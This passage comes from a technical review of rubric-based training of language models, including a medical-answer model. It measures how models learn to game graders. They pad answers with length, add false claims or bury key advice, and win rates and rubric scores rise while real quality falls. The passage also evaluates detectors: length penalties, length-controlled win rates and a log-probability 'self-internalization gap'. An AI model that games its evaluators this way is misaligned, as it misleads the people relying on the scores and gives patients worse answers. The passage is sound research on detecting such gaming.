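The strong-judge model of Mahmoud and colleagues gained about 7.0 points on HealthBench per thousand extra characters, which is why the two penalties applied to it earlier gave opposite results. The 4B model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained only 0.6 points per thousand, since its answers grew by 8,700 characters for 5.5 points of coverage. Almost any penalty would have turned that gain into a loss.

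Applying the penalty to several versions of the 4B model also shows its limits. The corrected scores below are an illustration, since the penalty was set for a different group of prompts:

| Model | Characters per answer | Coverage | Coverage after penalty | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,000 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 6,800 | 30.4 | 16.3 | 27.1 |
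| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 12.1 | 36.8 |

The corrected score rightly puts the base model first. But it gives the model with shorter answers 12.7 points more than the ordinary weighted-sum model, although the two are nearly equal in appropriateness. It also ranks the shorter answers above those of ProRubric, which score almost 10 points higher on the physicians' criteria. A length penalty lowers the score by the same amount for any extra text of the same length, whether that text is a repeated disclaimer or a useful question about the patient's age, and whether its claims are true or false.

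Correcting an overall preference for length can be revealing too. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* and from RubricArmor, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with AlpacaEval's baseline:

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 |

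Controlling for answer length reduces the *Chasing the Tail* gain from 12.3 points to 3.0 and the RubricArmor gain from 11.9 to 4.7. Much of the apparent improvement in this model was associated with longer answers. In a 3B model, the gains stayed about the same under this control, so gains from rubric training aren't always tied to longer answers.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

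Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. It compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in its instructions. At each checkpoint, the model gets the rubric and writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate the probability that the same model assigns to each answer with the rubric and without it.

Let $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ be the average log-probability per token of an answer in these two situations. The self-internalization gap is the average difference over all $N$ answers:

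$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\ell_j^{\text{prompt}} - \ell_j^{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the model can see the rubric. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.50$, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the model now writes much as it would if it could see the criteria.

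In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's rubric score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise during training will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak training judge, the gap levelled off or reversed partway through, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer without a panel could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training, although 100 steps is a wide margin in the medical runs, which lasted about 450 steps.

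The high correlation also explains why the gap can't reveal what the rubric omits. If the gap follows the panel's rubric score almost perfectly, it will rise whenever that score rises, even when the answers get worse in some other way. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint and did not show the loss that the rubric-free panel recorded.

The definition supports the same conclusion. The two situations differ only in the text of the rubric. If training teaches the model to add a false claim to its answers whether or not it sees the criteria, the claim is about equally probable in both situations and cancels out in the subtraction.

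### Four failures compared

The table below compares these designs on four failures. An entry is "measured" if an experiment or a documented case supports it, and "inferred" if it follows from how the design works. A buried decision is advice that is present but hard to find, like the late instruction to call 911 in the earlier example.

| Design | Padding | False claims | Buried decision | Unforeseen behaviour |
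|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | Likely (inferred) | If they know the subject (inferred) | Likely (inferred) | Sensed once, not identified (measured) |
| General criterion on scope and fit | Yes, with many false alarms (measured) | Unlikely (inferred) | Perhaps (inferred) | Sometimes, as with needless tests (measured) |
| Criteria revised by comparing answers | If the answers differ in it (inferred) | If the judge notices (inferred) | If the answers differ in it (inferred) | If the answers differ in it (inferred) |
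| Criteria against known tricks | If listed (inferred) | If listed (inferred) | If listed (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Rubric repaired by attacks | If the attacker tries it (inferred) | Some, as with Paris in Asia (measured) | If the attacker tries it (inferred) | If the attacker thinks of it (inferred) |
| Second judge with an outside rubric | Only when it displaces content (measured) | If a criterion covers them (inferred) | If a criterion covers it (inferred) | Some, as with template answers (measured) |
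| Length penalty | Yes, but also useful length (measured) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only if it adds length (inferred) |
| Self-internalization gap | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only if the rubric score falls (inferred) |
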